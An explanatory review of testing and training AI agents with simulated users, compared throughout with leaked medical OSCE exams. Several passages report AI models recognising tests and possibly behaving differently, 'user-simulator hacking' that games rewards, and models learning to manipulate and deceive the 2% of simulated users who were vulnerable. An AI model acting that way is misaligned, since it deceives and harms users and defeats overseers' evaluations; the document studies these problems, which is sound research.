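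Another way to make a test realistic is to start it from a real conversation. In some of its audits, Anthropic gives the tested model the beginning of a real session from inside the company and lets the investigator continue it. Anthropic chooses some of these sessions because a model did something destructive or reckless in the original, to see whether a new model would do the same.

However, Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly. They can tie the test too closely to one situation, and because a different model wrote the earlier replies, the new model has to continue a conversation in another model's style. The real user was also responding to the old model. If the new agent asks Maria Keller for her email address where the old one asked for an order number, her recorded reply no longer fits, and a simulator has to write her replies from then on.

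Researchers can also change the model instead of the test. Anthropic has experimented with inhibiting the internal representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. If a model behaves worse with those representations inhibited, its good behavior probably depended partly on recognizing the test. But the same intervention may also weaken something else, such as the model's general caution. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* addresses one version of this problem by intervening on individual neurons to separate a model's tendency to write that it is being tested from its tendency to refuse requests.

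A company could come closest to a covert visit by sending simulated customers to an agent that already serves real ones, through the same channel and with the same instructions and tools. It would need to set up accounts and orders that the agent can change without harming anyone. It should also measure how often the agent suspects that a real customer is a test, since doctors' detection forms are informative only if we know how often doctors mistake real patients for actors. If the agent suspected both groups equally often, and its internal activity did not differ between them either, the company could be fairly confident that the score did not result from the agent recognizing the test.

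## Experiments on leaked information

A doctor or an AI agent can also score well because the test provides information that would be missing in practice. The candidate may have seen the case before. One language model may write both sides of a conversation and so have access to both sides' information. Or the simulated person may reveal too much.

### Medical students who know the cases in advance

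In a randomized experiment, researchers leaked an eight-station OSCE to some of the 76 third-year medical students who took it. One group received a list of the station topics beforehand, another received detailed information about the content, and a control group received nothing.

| Average score (%) | No information | Station topics | Detailed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 67.4 | 73.6 | 81.8 |
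| Checklists | 60.3 | 64.9 | 79.1 |
| Rating scales | 77.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Oral questions | 48.6 | 64.3 | 88.8 |

Detailed information raised the total score by 14.4 points and the score on oral questions by 40. It raised scores on the rating scales by only 5.5 points, and a list of topics raised them almost as much. Knowing a case in advance seems to help students give the right answer much more than it improves how they deal with the patient. A leak should therefore do the most harm to scores that depend on a few specific facts or actions, such as τ-bench's database check.

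In another experiment, researchers leaked checklists or coached students for three of six stations. The informed students outperformed the others by about 7%. If that figure covers all six stations, the gain at the leaked ones was about 14%.

Studies of ordinary examinations have mostly found no such effect. Southern Illinois University randomly divided each of its senior classes from 1986 to 1990 into five groups, which took the same cases in turn over three weeks. Average scores did not rise consistently from the first group to the last. The University of Cambridge analysed 2,331 examination results from 2009 to 2013, when it did not keep early candidates apart from later ones. Students who started later were not more likely to pass. In paediatrics they scored 1.8 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.8), but most of the evidence for this difference came from a single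 year. The researchers concluded that schools have little need to keep early and late candidates apart.

*The effect of defined violations of test security on admissions outcomes* describes the findings on OSCE leaks as heterogeneous. However, the experiments measure how much a student gains from a leak, while the observational studies measure how much a whole group's average changes.

### Why flat scores do not rule out a leak

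If a quarter of the later students learned the full content of two of the eight stations and scored 14.4 points higher at each, their totals would rise by 3.6 points, which could take some of them over the pass mark. The whole later group's average would rise by only 0.9 points (0.25 × 3.6). Even with five years of results, the Cambridge researchers could estimate the difference between days in paediatrics only to within about 1 point either way, so they could easily have missed such a rise.

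Pass rates are even less informative, because 97% of the Cambridge candidates passed. The researchers calculated that they had less than a 50% chance of detecting an increase from 96.5% to 98.5%.

A leak can also lower some scores. Another UK medical school investigated after students discussed collusion on an online discussion board. Its 255 third-year students had taken a 15-station OSCE over two days. The average mark was 390 on the first day and 397 on the second, a difference that chance could explain. But in one part of a pathology station, 82 students on the second day wrongly gave the diagnosis that had been correct on the first. If half the students sat on each day, this was nearly two thirds of the second group. Some may have made the same mistake independently, but the number is hard to explain unless many had heard the old answer. Because the leak made these students lose marks,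 a comparison of average scores would have missed it, and the lower marks could even have looked like evidence against collusion.

Students may also choose not to tell the school about a leak. In *The OSCE supporting a hidden curriculum of academic misconduct*, a student told researchers that morning candidates were passing on the cases to afternoon candidates. Student representatives disagreed with the practice but did not report it to the faculty.

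Comparing whole years or semesters can also miss the effect of leaked information, because every group may have it. *Promoting motivation and reducing stress in medical students by utilizing self-determination theory* reports that results on an unchanged psychiatry OSCE with four cases had not improved over several semesters, and infers that knowing the examination in advance gives no advantage. But results would also stay flat if each class heard about the cases from the class before and benefited equally.

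### Changing the case behind the complaint

*Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination* (Spanke, Raus and colleagues, 2019) describes a defense against leaks used at the University of Greifswald in Germany. In earlier examinations, which ran over three days, staff had noticed that later students worked faster and acted on facts they had not asked the patient about. Some students diagnosed the patient without finishing the history or the physical examination.

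The school therefore published the five complaints students would meet, such as chest pain, but prepared two or three possible causes for each. Before a student entered, the examiner randomly chose the cause the standardized patient would portray. The checklist stayed the same, since a student should investigate chest pain thoroughly whether it comes from the heart or acid reflux.

Giving students different causes of the same complaint makes the test slightly less equal. Average grades for different causes differed by 0.03 to 0.4 on a five-point scale, and students did worst relative to their classmates when the chest pain came from the heart. After adjustment for students' skills, the choice of cause explained 4% to 9% of the variation in grades at a station, while the choice of examiner explained 20% to 50%. Spanke and colleagues reasonably conclude that training examiners matters more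 for fairness than giving everyone the same case. They believe students now take more complete histories, but they did not measure this.

### Benchmark tasks in training data

An AI agent can see a case in advance if its training data include the benchmark. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) describes an experiment much like the randomized OSCE leak, but with language models that recommend products or other items. The researchers mixed data from the evaluation datasets with data from six other sources in controlled proportions, then trained models further on the mixtures. Comparing these contaminated models with clean ones showed that earlier exposure can distort the evaluation.

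The amount of distortion would probably differ for a customer-service agent. A recommender only needs to remember the right item, but an agent that remembers a τ-bench task still has to complete the conversation. The agent would know which database change to make, though, and could make it even if the simulated customer explained the request badly.

Developers can't estimate the effect of leaked tasks by comparing old and new models on a public benchmark, because newer models are usually both more capable and more likely to have seen the tasks. The model playing the customer may also have seen them, as Seshadri and colleagues suspected of Sonnet 4.5.

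The pathology station suggests a more useful check, in which the wrong answers are more informative than the average score. In the invented task about Maria Keller's lamp, the correct action is to send the white version because black is out of stock. A developer could put the black lamp back in stock and change nothing else. An agent that still sends the white one may be repeating a remembered answer, especially if it makes few such mistakes on newly written tasks.

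### One model that writes both sides

In 2024, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured what happens when a single language model writes an entire conversation. They used 90 social scenarios, each with two characters who had private goals. In one, a seller wants $100 for a chair and a buyer wants to pay $80. The researchers compared three arrangements:

- One model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation.
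- Two copies of a model each played one character and saw only that character's information.
- Two copies each played one character, but each could also see the other's information.

They ran 450 conversations per arrangement with each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-4 then rated how well the characters achieved their goals. Both arrangements with shared information scored significantly higher overall than the one without it.

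The third arrangement, in which separate copies could see each other's information, helps explain why. In a cooperative task where two strangers had to discover a mutual friend, these copies did about as well as the single writer, so access to the information was enough to explain the single writer's advantage. The single writer also first mentioned the friend's name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate copies without shared information. It had both lists of friends, so it could "guess" the name.

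When one model wrote both characters bargaining over a sale, they reached a deal in 94% of conversations, compared with 30% when separate copies of the model saw only their own side's information. Letting the copies see the other side's information did not raise their rate to the single model's. A model that writes both characters can simply have them agree. No people did the bargaining, so the experiment can't show which rate is closer to how often people would reach a deal.

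Zhou, Su and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by a single writer, then had it play one character without access to the other's information. After training, it reached a deal in 93% of sales but barely improved at finding mutual friends. In one example it asked the stranger about a string of names. It had learned to guess early, as the single writer did, but lacked the information that made the writer's guesses correct.

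Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better without shared information. But a single model writing a whole conversation would still know both sides' information, which matters to a developer who uses such conversations as training data. τ-bench avoids this leak even when the same model plays the agent and the customer, because each copy gets only its own instructions. The human raters in the experiment found the single writer's conversations more natural, so a developer who judges transcripts by their realism could choose the version with the leak.

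### Simulated users who give away the answer

Information can also leak when one model reveals too much to another. Researchers noticed this in tests of conversational recommenders, which suggest films or other items after discussing a person's tastes. A simulated user was told which film it wanted and was supposed to describe its preferences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) notes that such users hint at the chosen item.

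*How Reliable is Your Simulator?* (Zhu, Huang and Sang, 2024) found that one widely noted simulator sometimes stated the title of the film the recommender was supposed to suggest. In other cases, the recorded human conversation that opened the test already contained the title. For ReDial, a dataset of film discussions, the table gives the share of conversations in which a recommender's top suggestion was the right film.

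| Recommender | Original test | Leaked successes excluded | Simulator not told the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 22.0% | 4.4% | 20.9% |
| UniCRS | 21.9% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| KBRD | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| BARCOR | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.0% |

ChatGPT's fall from 22.0% to 4.4% probably exaggerates the effect of leaks. The middle column excludes every success that involved a leak, including those in which the recommender would have found the film anyway, but still counts leaked conversations that failed.

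The last column is a fairer comparison. Zhu, Huang and Sang built a simulator that knew the film's attributes but not its title. With this simulator, ChatGPT did almost as well as before, while UniCRS lost two thirds of its successes. The two had looked equally good in the original test, but without the title ChatGPT was nearly three times as successful, so the leak had apparently hidden a large difference between them. The comparison does not isolate the leak perfectly, because the new simulator also handled small talk differently and some of the opening conversations still contained the title.

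*Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2025) went further by giving its simulated users no target at all and letting them discover their preferences during the conversation. This is closer to how many people choose a film, but success is harder to define without one right answer. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists leaked information among three critical challenges, describing simulators that repeat items from the user's profile word for word. Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers also often gave information too early.

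### A simulated patient who knows the diagnosis

Suppose a developer tests a medical agent on an invented patient, a 34-year-old woman with an overactive thyroid. The simulator's instructions include her diagnosis and her symptoms, which are tiredness, weight loss, a racing heart, sweating and trembling hands. A real patient with this condition might say only that she is tired all the time.

The simulator can reveal the answer without naming the condition. If the agent asks how she is sleeping, the simulated patient may reply that her heart races, she is always too hot, and she has lost weight despite eating well. All of this is true, but the model has picked the facts that point to the thyroid. If the agent asks about her eyes, which the instructions don't mention, she may say that they feel gritty and seem to bulge. The model has invented symptoms that often accompany an overactive thyroid.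 And if the agent asks about low mood or stress at work, she may firmly deny both, because they would suggest another explanation for her tiredness.

An agent could then make the right diagnosis after three vague questions. Its score would suggest that it can take a medical history, even though the simulator had volunteered most of the information it needed. One way to detect this is to give a separate model only the patient's first reply and ask for a diagnosis. If that model diagnoses a thyroid problem much more often than it does from real patients' first replies, the simulator is revealing too much.

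A patient's openness can greatly affect an agent's score. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) had seven language models diagnose 300 simulated patients. Qwen-2.5-72B was right 84.5% of the time when patients answered openly and precisely, and 69.2% when each patient had two barriers to communication, such as a poor memory or reluctance to mention drinking. The other models lost between 15.6 and 24.5 percentage points. Some of this loss came from vague or rambling answers rather than withheld facts. The experiment had no real patients for comparison.

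### Withholding the diagnosis

The simplest defense is to leave the diagnosis out of the simulator's instructions. *VeriSim* gives the model that plays the patient the symptoms, medicines, past conditions, procedures and allergies, and tells it to express uncertainty if the doctor asks what is wrong.

The prompt that Mansouri and colleagues published includes an instruction never to name the diagnosis, with a blank where the software inserts that name. If the software fills the blank as printed, the model learns the diagnosis from that instruction. A safer design would keep the banned words in a separate program that checks the model's replies.

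Even a model that is not given the diagnosis may infer it. Any capable language model would link weight loss, a racing heart and trembling hands to a thyroid problem. The film simulator that knew only attributes has a similar weakness, since Zhu, Huang and Sang still attributed a few successes to information leaked in its replies.

Withholding the diagnosis also makes some patients less realistic. Someone who has had asthma for 20 years knows it and will probably say so. Others arrive with a theory from the internet, which may be right. A developer should therefore decide for each case what the patient would not know, and withhold only that.

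### Disclosing a fact only when asked

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, try to control when the patient reveals each fact. Their system, EasyMED, which they built for training medical students, handles each question in three steps:

1. One model assigns the question to one of 31 categories, such as when the symptom began, allergies, or family history.
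2. The system looks up the matching fact in the patient's record.
3. A second model puts that fact into the words of a patient with a given personality, such as an anxious one.

If the doctor asks the woman with the overactive thyroid about her sleep, the system should find the entry on sleep and leave out her weight and her trembling hands. The first step chose the right category for 96.3% of 4,631 test questions, or all but about one in 27. Students' real questions may be harder to classify, because reviewers had removed ambiguous questions from the test.

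EasyMED scored 98.2 out of 100 for controlled disclosure, compared with 98.5 for human standardized patients and 96.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary instructions. GPT-4o judged the answers on a five-point scale, on which EasyMED's lead over Gemini is only about a tenth of a point. The human answers came from two training books for standardized patients, so the comparison shows that EasyMED discloses facts much as a textbook standardized patient should, but not that real patients do.

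The three-step control is also less strict than it appears. In the formula and prompt that Zhang and colleagues publish, the second model receives the whole case as well as the category of the question, so it still has to leave out the other facts, much as an ordinary simulator does. Giving it only the fact from the second step would prevent it from revealing the others, though the patient might then sound disjointed.

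The largest loss of realism comes from a rule that stops students from cheating by getting the entire history with one request. If the doctor asks the patient to describe her current condition, the patient is supposed to say that she isn't sure how to explain it and ask for specific questions. But many real patients would answer such an open question at length, and good doctors often begin with one. An agent tested or trained on EasyMED could learn to avoid open questions and work through a list instead.

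### Checking each reply

*VeriSim* adds a verifier that checks each reply before the doctor sees it. A language model first splits the reply into individual medical claims. For each claim, the system retrieves the five closest entries from a large index of medical terms, so it can recognize "my blood pressure pill" as a drug in the patient's record. The model then compares the claims with the record. If it finds an invented fact, the patient model gets an explanation of what was wrong and has to rewrite the reply. After two failed rewrites, the patient says something harmless, such as "I'm not sure, can you ask me something else?"

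| | No check | Check by prompt alone | Full verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of invented facts | 24.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| Realism (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.05 |

In a separate test on 200 claims, the verifier caught 71 of 79 inventions and wrongly rejected 5 of 121 supported claims. It should therefore catch most invented symptoms, such as bulging eyes. But the test didn't measure leaks of true facts. If the woman with the overactive thyroid lists all her real symptoms when asked about her sleep, the reply passes because every claim matches the record.

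Mansouri and colleagues give the verifier the diagnosis so that it can detect leaks, and their human raters had to note whether a patient had revealed the diagnosis. However, they report no separate leak rate, and the verifier's published criteria cover invented facts, unexplained omissions and contradictions. To catch the leak about sleep, the verifier would also have to check whether the doctor had asked for each fact.

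The full verifier lowered the realism rating by only 0.13 points. That may understate the loss of realism, because raters who judge one conversation at a time can't see which kinds of patient are missing. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that real patients sometimes report events that never happened. A verifier that rejects every unsupported claim removes these mistakes, so a medical agent never has to notice that a patient has misremembered a medicine.

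EasyMED and *VeriSim* instruct the patient to answer only what the doctor asks, but real patients volunteer some facts and hold back others. With enough recorded consultations, a developer could estimate how often patients mention each fact unprompted. If 40% of patients with an overactive thyroid bring up their weight loss before the doctor asks, a program could have the simulator do the same in 40% of conversations and wait to be asked in the rest.

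## Training experiments and overfitting to the simulator

A simulated customer who reveals too much inflates an agent's score on one test. If a developer also trains the agent with that simulator, the agent can learn to depend on customers doing so.

### How training finds a simulator's quirks

Most of the recent experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The agent attempts the same task in several separate conversations with the simulator, and the training procedure then compares each conversation's reward with the average for the group:

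advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes the agent's choices in that conversation slightly more likely, and a negative one makes them slightly less likely. If six of eight conversations succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure −1.73. In the simplest version, the same advantage applies to everything the agent wrote in the conversation, whether or not it helped. Over thousands of conversations, any habit that tends to accompany success with this simulator therefore becomes more common, even if the association is weak.

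Suppose the simulated customers in an invented shop always give every detail in their first message. The agent doesn't need to ask them anything, and a question confuses 5% of them so badly that the task fails. Questions confuse 5% of real customers too, but 40% of real customers leave out a detail, and an agent that doesn't ask will guess it wrongly. If the agent can carry out a share c of requests once it has the details, and skips the question in a share q of conversations, then

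success with the simulator = c × (0.95 × (1 − q) + q)

success with people = c × (0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q).

| Stage of training | Can carry out the request (c) | Skips the question (q) | Success with the simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 10% | 57% | 55% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 77% | 70% |
| 2 | 88% | 40% | 85% | 71% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| 4 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 56% |

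At first both success rates rise, because the agent is mostly learning to use its tools. After that, it can gain more reward only by asking fewer questions. A developer who watched only the reward would keep the last version, which serves people little better than the untrained agent.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar pattern, which it calls "user-simulator hacking". The researchers trained one agent with a simulator set to a low temperature, which makes a language model's wording more predictable, and another with the same simulator at a high temperature. The agent trained with the more predictable simulator earned more reward, and earned it faster. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in τ²-bench, that agent's success rose and then fell, while the other agent's held up better. GPT-4.1 is also a language model, so the experiment shows overfitting to one simulator but not how much this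 would affect the agent's work with people.

### Two results from 2024

An agent can also overfit to the model that judges it. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to pursue goals in social role-plays. The model learned from GPT-4's conversations and its own, and the training aimed to raise GPT-4's ratings of its goal completion. People also rated the trained model higher than the original, so the training did help. But GPT-4's ratings rose faster than people's, which widened the gap between them as training went on. People rated the best trained model 4.29 for goal completion and an agent based on GPT-4 5.25.

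Some later researchers have used different judges for training and testing. Suh and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, trained with two language models as judges and tested with three others. Using different judges can reveal that an agent has learned the preferences of particular judges, but not that it exploits a preference most language models share, such as one for long answers.

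Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models using approval from simulated users, such as a thumbs-up, as the reward. Some of these users were easy to manipulate, and the models reliably learned manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

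Ordinary checks could easily miss this. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user (0.98^50), and harm confined to 2% of users barely changes an average. Williams and Carroll also tried further safety training and filtering out bad conversations with language models. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

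The researchers decided how gullible the simulated users were, so the experiment can't show how often such training would harm real ones. But it does show that making the simulator more realistic won't always solve the problem. Some real people are easy to manipulate, so a perfectly realistic set of simulated users would include people like them, and a model rewarded for approval could still learn to exploit them. To prevent that, the developer has to change the reward.

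### Assistants trained in simulation and tested with people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to help with documents, programming and mathematics. GPT-4o-mini played the user. To judge a reply, the method simulates the next few turns of the conversation and calculates

reward = task score − length penalty + judge's rating.

For a document, for example, the task score measures how similar it is to a published article that the simulated user wants to reproduce. The length penalty discourages conversations that take a long time to read, and a language model rates how engaging the assistant is. Because the reward also depends on later turns, a useful question can receive a higher reward than an immediate answer based on a wrong guess.

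Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Compared with people using the original model, those using the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent less time than people using a version of the original that had only been told to ask questions. So training an assistant with an ordinary role-playing simulator can help people.

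The trained assistant may still have learned to ask too readily. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model. But it also failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear questions, up from 10%. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. Such questions don't waste GPT-4o-mini's time as they would a person's, although the length penalty discourages them somewhat.

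Suh and colleagues isolated the effect of the simulator. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same procedure and the same two judges, whose average score was the reward. Only the simulated user differed. There were four versions, all built from one larger Qwen model:

- Plain role-play, in which the model follows an instruction to act as a user with a certain goal.
- Role-play with real openings, in which the first message comes from a real user in WildChat.
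- Role-play with real openings and personas, such as an impatient user.
- A fine-tuned simulator, which learned from real users' messages in WildChat and also starts from real openings.

The table compares the resulting assistants. The first column of results gives the judges' scores, out of 100, when the user was played by another fine-tuned simulator that none of the assistants had interacted with before. In WildBench, each assistant writes the last reply in 1,024 real conversations, and language models decide which assistant's reply meets more items on a checklist.

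| Simulator used in training | Score with an unfamiliar simulator | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | | |
| Plain role-play | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real openings | 74.7 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Real openings and personas | 76.8 | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

For the last column, 283 people worked on the same three kinds of writing that Wu and colleagues had used. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one each time. They liked the assistant trained with plain role-play no better than the untrained one (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to both of the others, choosing it over the one trained with plain role-play 57.3% of the time.

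Suh and colleagues conclude that developers should base simulators on real human behavior. The result supports this, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned simulator started from real opening messages and the plain role-player did not, so the test with people measured the effect of both changes together. On WildBench, real openings alone raised the win rate by 4.5 points, out of a 13-point gap between the two simulators. WildBench also draws on the same collection of users as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, though not the same conversations, and this overlap probably favors that simulator.

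Plain role-play helped in one study and not in the other, even though Suh and colleagues adapted their role-play instruction from *CollabLLM*. Wu and colleagues trained a larger assistant, included documents in its training, and rewarded it partly for matching a reference text. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on general conversation and based its reward only on the judges' opinions. The tests also differed, as one involved rating a single assistant after a long session and the other involved choosing between two replies. Any of these differences might explain the results. A useful next experiment would train the same assistant with plain role-play under each reward and have people compare the two versions.

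### An agent that learned to ask programmers questions

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on software problems and online research. They made the user's request vague and gave the precise version only to the simulator, GPT-5-Nano. The model being trained could ask the simulator for the missing details.

The reward had three parts. The agent earned points for solving the task. It gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer, and lost 0.1 for a question the user could not answer or 0.5 for one that would require real work, such as inspecting the code. It also gained 0.05 for following the user's preferences, such as having all questions asked at the start, and lost points for violating them.

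The smaller parts of the reward mattered. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only task success, the agent became about as good at locating the code to change, but its score for following preferences on those problems fell from 69 to 57. When they rewarded task success and easy questions but not preferences, the agent complied with a request for answers in a particular data format only about 30% of the time, down from nearly 100%. Training can therefore remove good conduct that the reward leaves out, even if the simulator makes no errors.

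Sun and colleagues tested the full version with 33 people who had programming experience, on 100 software tasks per agent. The full version received an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems and the original solved 70%, so its higher rating probably came from how it dealt with people. Participants thought it asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of cases.

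The trained agent's hard questions stayed rare in simulation, but with people it asked more of them than the other agents did. Some participants found its questions excessive or generic, and said it repeated itself when they didn't have the details. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's estimate of effort differs from people's. Part of the problem may be that GPT-5-Nano had the precise request in its instructions and could look up an answer without effort.

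### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

Testing with people is expensive, so many researchers test a trained agent with simulators that weren't used in its training. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5-Nano, the simulator used in training, with four other models, their agent's score for locating code stayed between 55 and 58. Its score for asking only easy questions ranged more widely, from 75 to 89, but the score with GPT-5-Nano was near the bottom of that range, so there was no sign that the agent depended on the simulator it was trained with. Yet when the same agent worked with people, it asked more hard questions than the simulations had suggested. All five simulators had been given the precise request, so they could all have misjudged how much effort a question takes to answer.

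The experiment by Suh and colleagues shows a similar risk. The assistant trained with plain role-play gained 20 points with its own simulator and 12 with the unfamiliar one, but people did not prefer it to the untrained assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest tests across simulators as a practical substitute for tests with people. These tests correctly identified the better of the two trained assistants, but a developer relying on them would have expected plain role-play to produce an improvement that people didn't notice. The same two judges scored both the training and these tests, so some of the 12 points may reflect the judges' preferences.

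The newest large experiment uses far more capable models. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on human conversations, including some in which users reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. They also taught it 13 awkward habits of real users, such as keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the goal, or not answering a question. They then froze the simulator and trained an agent with it, using each task's measure of success as the main reward.

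Across eight kinds of task, this agent did better than one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and this held for each of the nine unfamiliar simulators that played the user in the test. Phan and colleagues improved it further by having a coach model turn the simulator's private thoughts into advice during training. The agent never saw those thoughts, so it didn't need them after training.

The agent won with all nine simulators, which is good evidence that it didn't merely learn one simulator's habits. But the nine results aren't fully independent, because language models learn from much of the same text and often share faults. The test also included no human users, and the earlier experiments show that people can judge an agent differently than models do.

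Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people and in 82% to 84% when leading models play the customer. The 63.6% figure is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, some of the roughly 20-point gap comes from the better agent rather than the easier customers.

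A larger simulator is not necessarily a better training partner. In a pilot, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a small agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks with either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter model as the customer, then tested each version with both. Which one was the better training partner depended on when training stopped and which model played the customer in the test. After eight passes through the tasks, the average difference was 1.5 points, well within the noise. Suh and colleagues also found no significant benefit from larger role-playing models, but their fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant when they increased it from 14 to 32 billion parameters. More capacity seems to help a model imitate people if it has human data to learn from.

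### Customers who don't cooperate

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, tested what an agent fails to learn from cooperative customers. They built simulated customers who request services the agent can't provide, chat about unrelated subjects, lose patience, or send very short or unfinished messages. Separate programs track what the customer has said and make sure the agent eventually gets all the necessary facts, so missing information alone can't explain a failure.

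Three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters learned by imitating successful conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and a cooperative customer, without receiving any reward. On 89 booking tasks, their success rates with cooperative customers rose from mostly below 4% to over 90%. They improved much less with difficult customers, particularly those who wanted unavailable services or wrote incomplete messages. When a message was incomplete, the trained models invented tool settings more often than untrained models did.

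The experiment shows that copying conversations with easy customers prepares an agent poorly for difficult ones, even when there is no reward to exploit. Shim and colleagues did not train a second set of models with difficult customers included, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would solve the problem. Nine people compared the realism of the simulated dialogues, but none of them talked to a trained agent.

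Difficult behavior by simulated customers can also cause failures that would not happen in real service. In these tests, agents had at most 30 steps to finish a task. All the models apologized much more to impatient customers, and Shim and colleagues think this used up steps and provoked further complaints. An agent trained under this limit might learn to stop apologizing, which would raise its score but might annoy real customers.

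### What medical students learn from simulation

Medical students also learn to perform for the test. Students who expect a checklist may ask every patient about smoking, allergies and family history because each question earns a mark, while paying little attention to the answers. In the randomized experiment with a leaked OSCE, checklist scores rose much more than broader ratings of the same performance. Similarly, GPT-4's ratings rose more than people's in *SOTOPIA-π*.

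Medical educators have also studied whether more realistic simulation teaches more. In 2012 Geoffrey Norman and colleagues reviewed 24 studies that compared elaborate simulators with simple ones for skills such as surgery, resuscitation and listening to the heart. Trainees learned from both kinds, and the elaborate simulators usually improved performance by only 1% or 2% more than the simple ones.

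Norman and colleagues were writing about physical resemblance, which is a different kind of realism, so their finding need not conflict with the benefit that Suh and colleagues found from human data. A trainee who practises stitching on a simple model knows that real skin bleeds, and can still learn the movement. An agent in training gets no such correction from outside the simulation, so if every simulated customer answers every question, it won't learn in training that real customers sometimes don't. In both cases, the differences between simulation and reality that are worth fixing are those that change what the learner has to do.

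Zhang and colleagues compared training with EasyMED, a simulated patient, to training with human standardized patients. Fourteen medical students practised for four weeks. Seven used EasyMED for two weeks and then human standardized patients for two weeks, and the other seven did the reverse. The students took an OSCE before, between and after the two periods, with different cases each time. Two doctors who didn't know which group a student was in scored the exams.

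| | EasyMED first | Human standardized patients first |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 70.6 | 69.8 |
| Gain in weeks 1 and 2 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| Gain in weeks 3 and 4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Final score | 87.4 | 85.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that EasyMED teaches about as well as human standardized patients. But with seven students per group, the 3.3-point difference in the first two weeks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 12, so either method could be considerably better. The study also had no untrained group, so some of the early gain may have come from getting used to the examination or from the students' other studies. By the second period, most students had little room to improve.

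Sessions with EasyMED were also longer, averaging 29 minutes compared with 15 with a human, partly because students had to type. Afterwards, EasyMED told students which questions on its checklist they had missed. If the examiners' scoring rewarded similar questions, part of the gain could be the kind of checklist learning described above. A session with EasyMED cost $0.73, compared with $52.95 with a human, and students felt much less anxious, so it may be worth using even if it teaches slightly less per hour.

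The study is nevertheless better designed in one respect than most of the experiments with AI agents, because its learners trained with a simulator and then took a separate test that people scored. But the study didn't include real patients, so it can't show whether students who practised with EasyMED took better histories in a clinic.

### How well the remedies work

Training with several simulators should help because a habit that works with only one of them earns less reward overall. The evidence is mostly indirect. *LOGIGEN* found that making one simulator less predictable helped, but none of these experiments compared a single simulator with a mixture for the same amount of training. A mixture of similar assistants might also be less varied than it looks. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work on a cooperative cooking game, where agents trained with one another could develop conventions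 that failed with people. An agent trained with a model of human play coordinated better with real players.

Personas are easy to add, but on their own they seem to help little. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, adding personas to real users' opening messages raised the score with the unfamiliar simulator by 2 points. But in a direct comparison on WildBench, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. Taking the first message from a real user had a clearer effect, with a 55.2% win rate over plain role-play. Sun and colleagues had more success with varied preferences, and their agent also improved on eight preferences that were absent from its training. But they rewarded the agent directly for following preferences, so their result doesn't show that variety alone makes an agent adaptable.

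Suh and colleagues also propose updating the simulator during training. As the agent changes, it may lead the simulator into conversations unlike any in its data, where the simulator's replies become less realistic and easier to exploit. The developer could release each improved agent to a small group of people and retrain the simulator on their conversations. This is plausible, but Suh and colleagues did not test it, and it requires much of the human participation that simulation was meant to avoid.

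They also suggest a version that needs less computation, which starts from a point in a real conversation and simulates only the next few turns. This gives the simulator less time to drift, but the agent may not learn strategies whose benefits come later. Wu and colleagues' results are encouraging on that point, since looking two turns ahead worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply and gave them a good balance between performance and computation.

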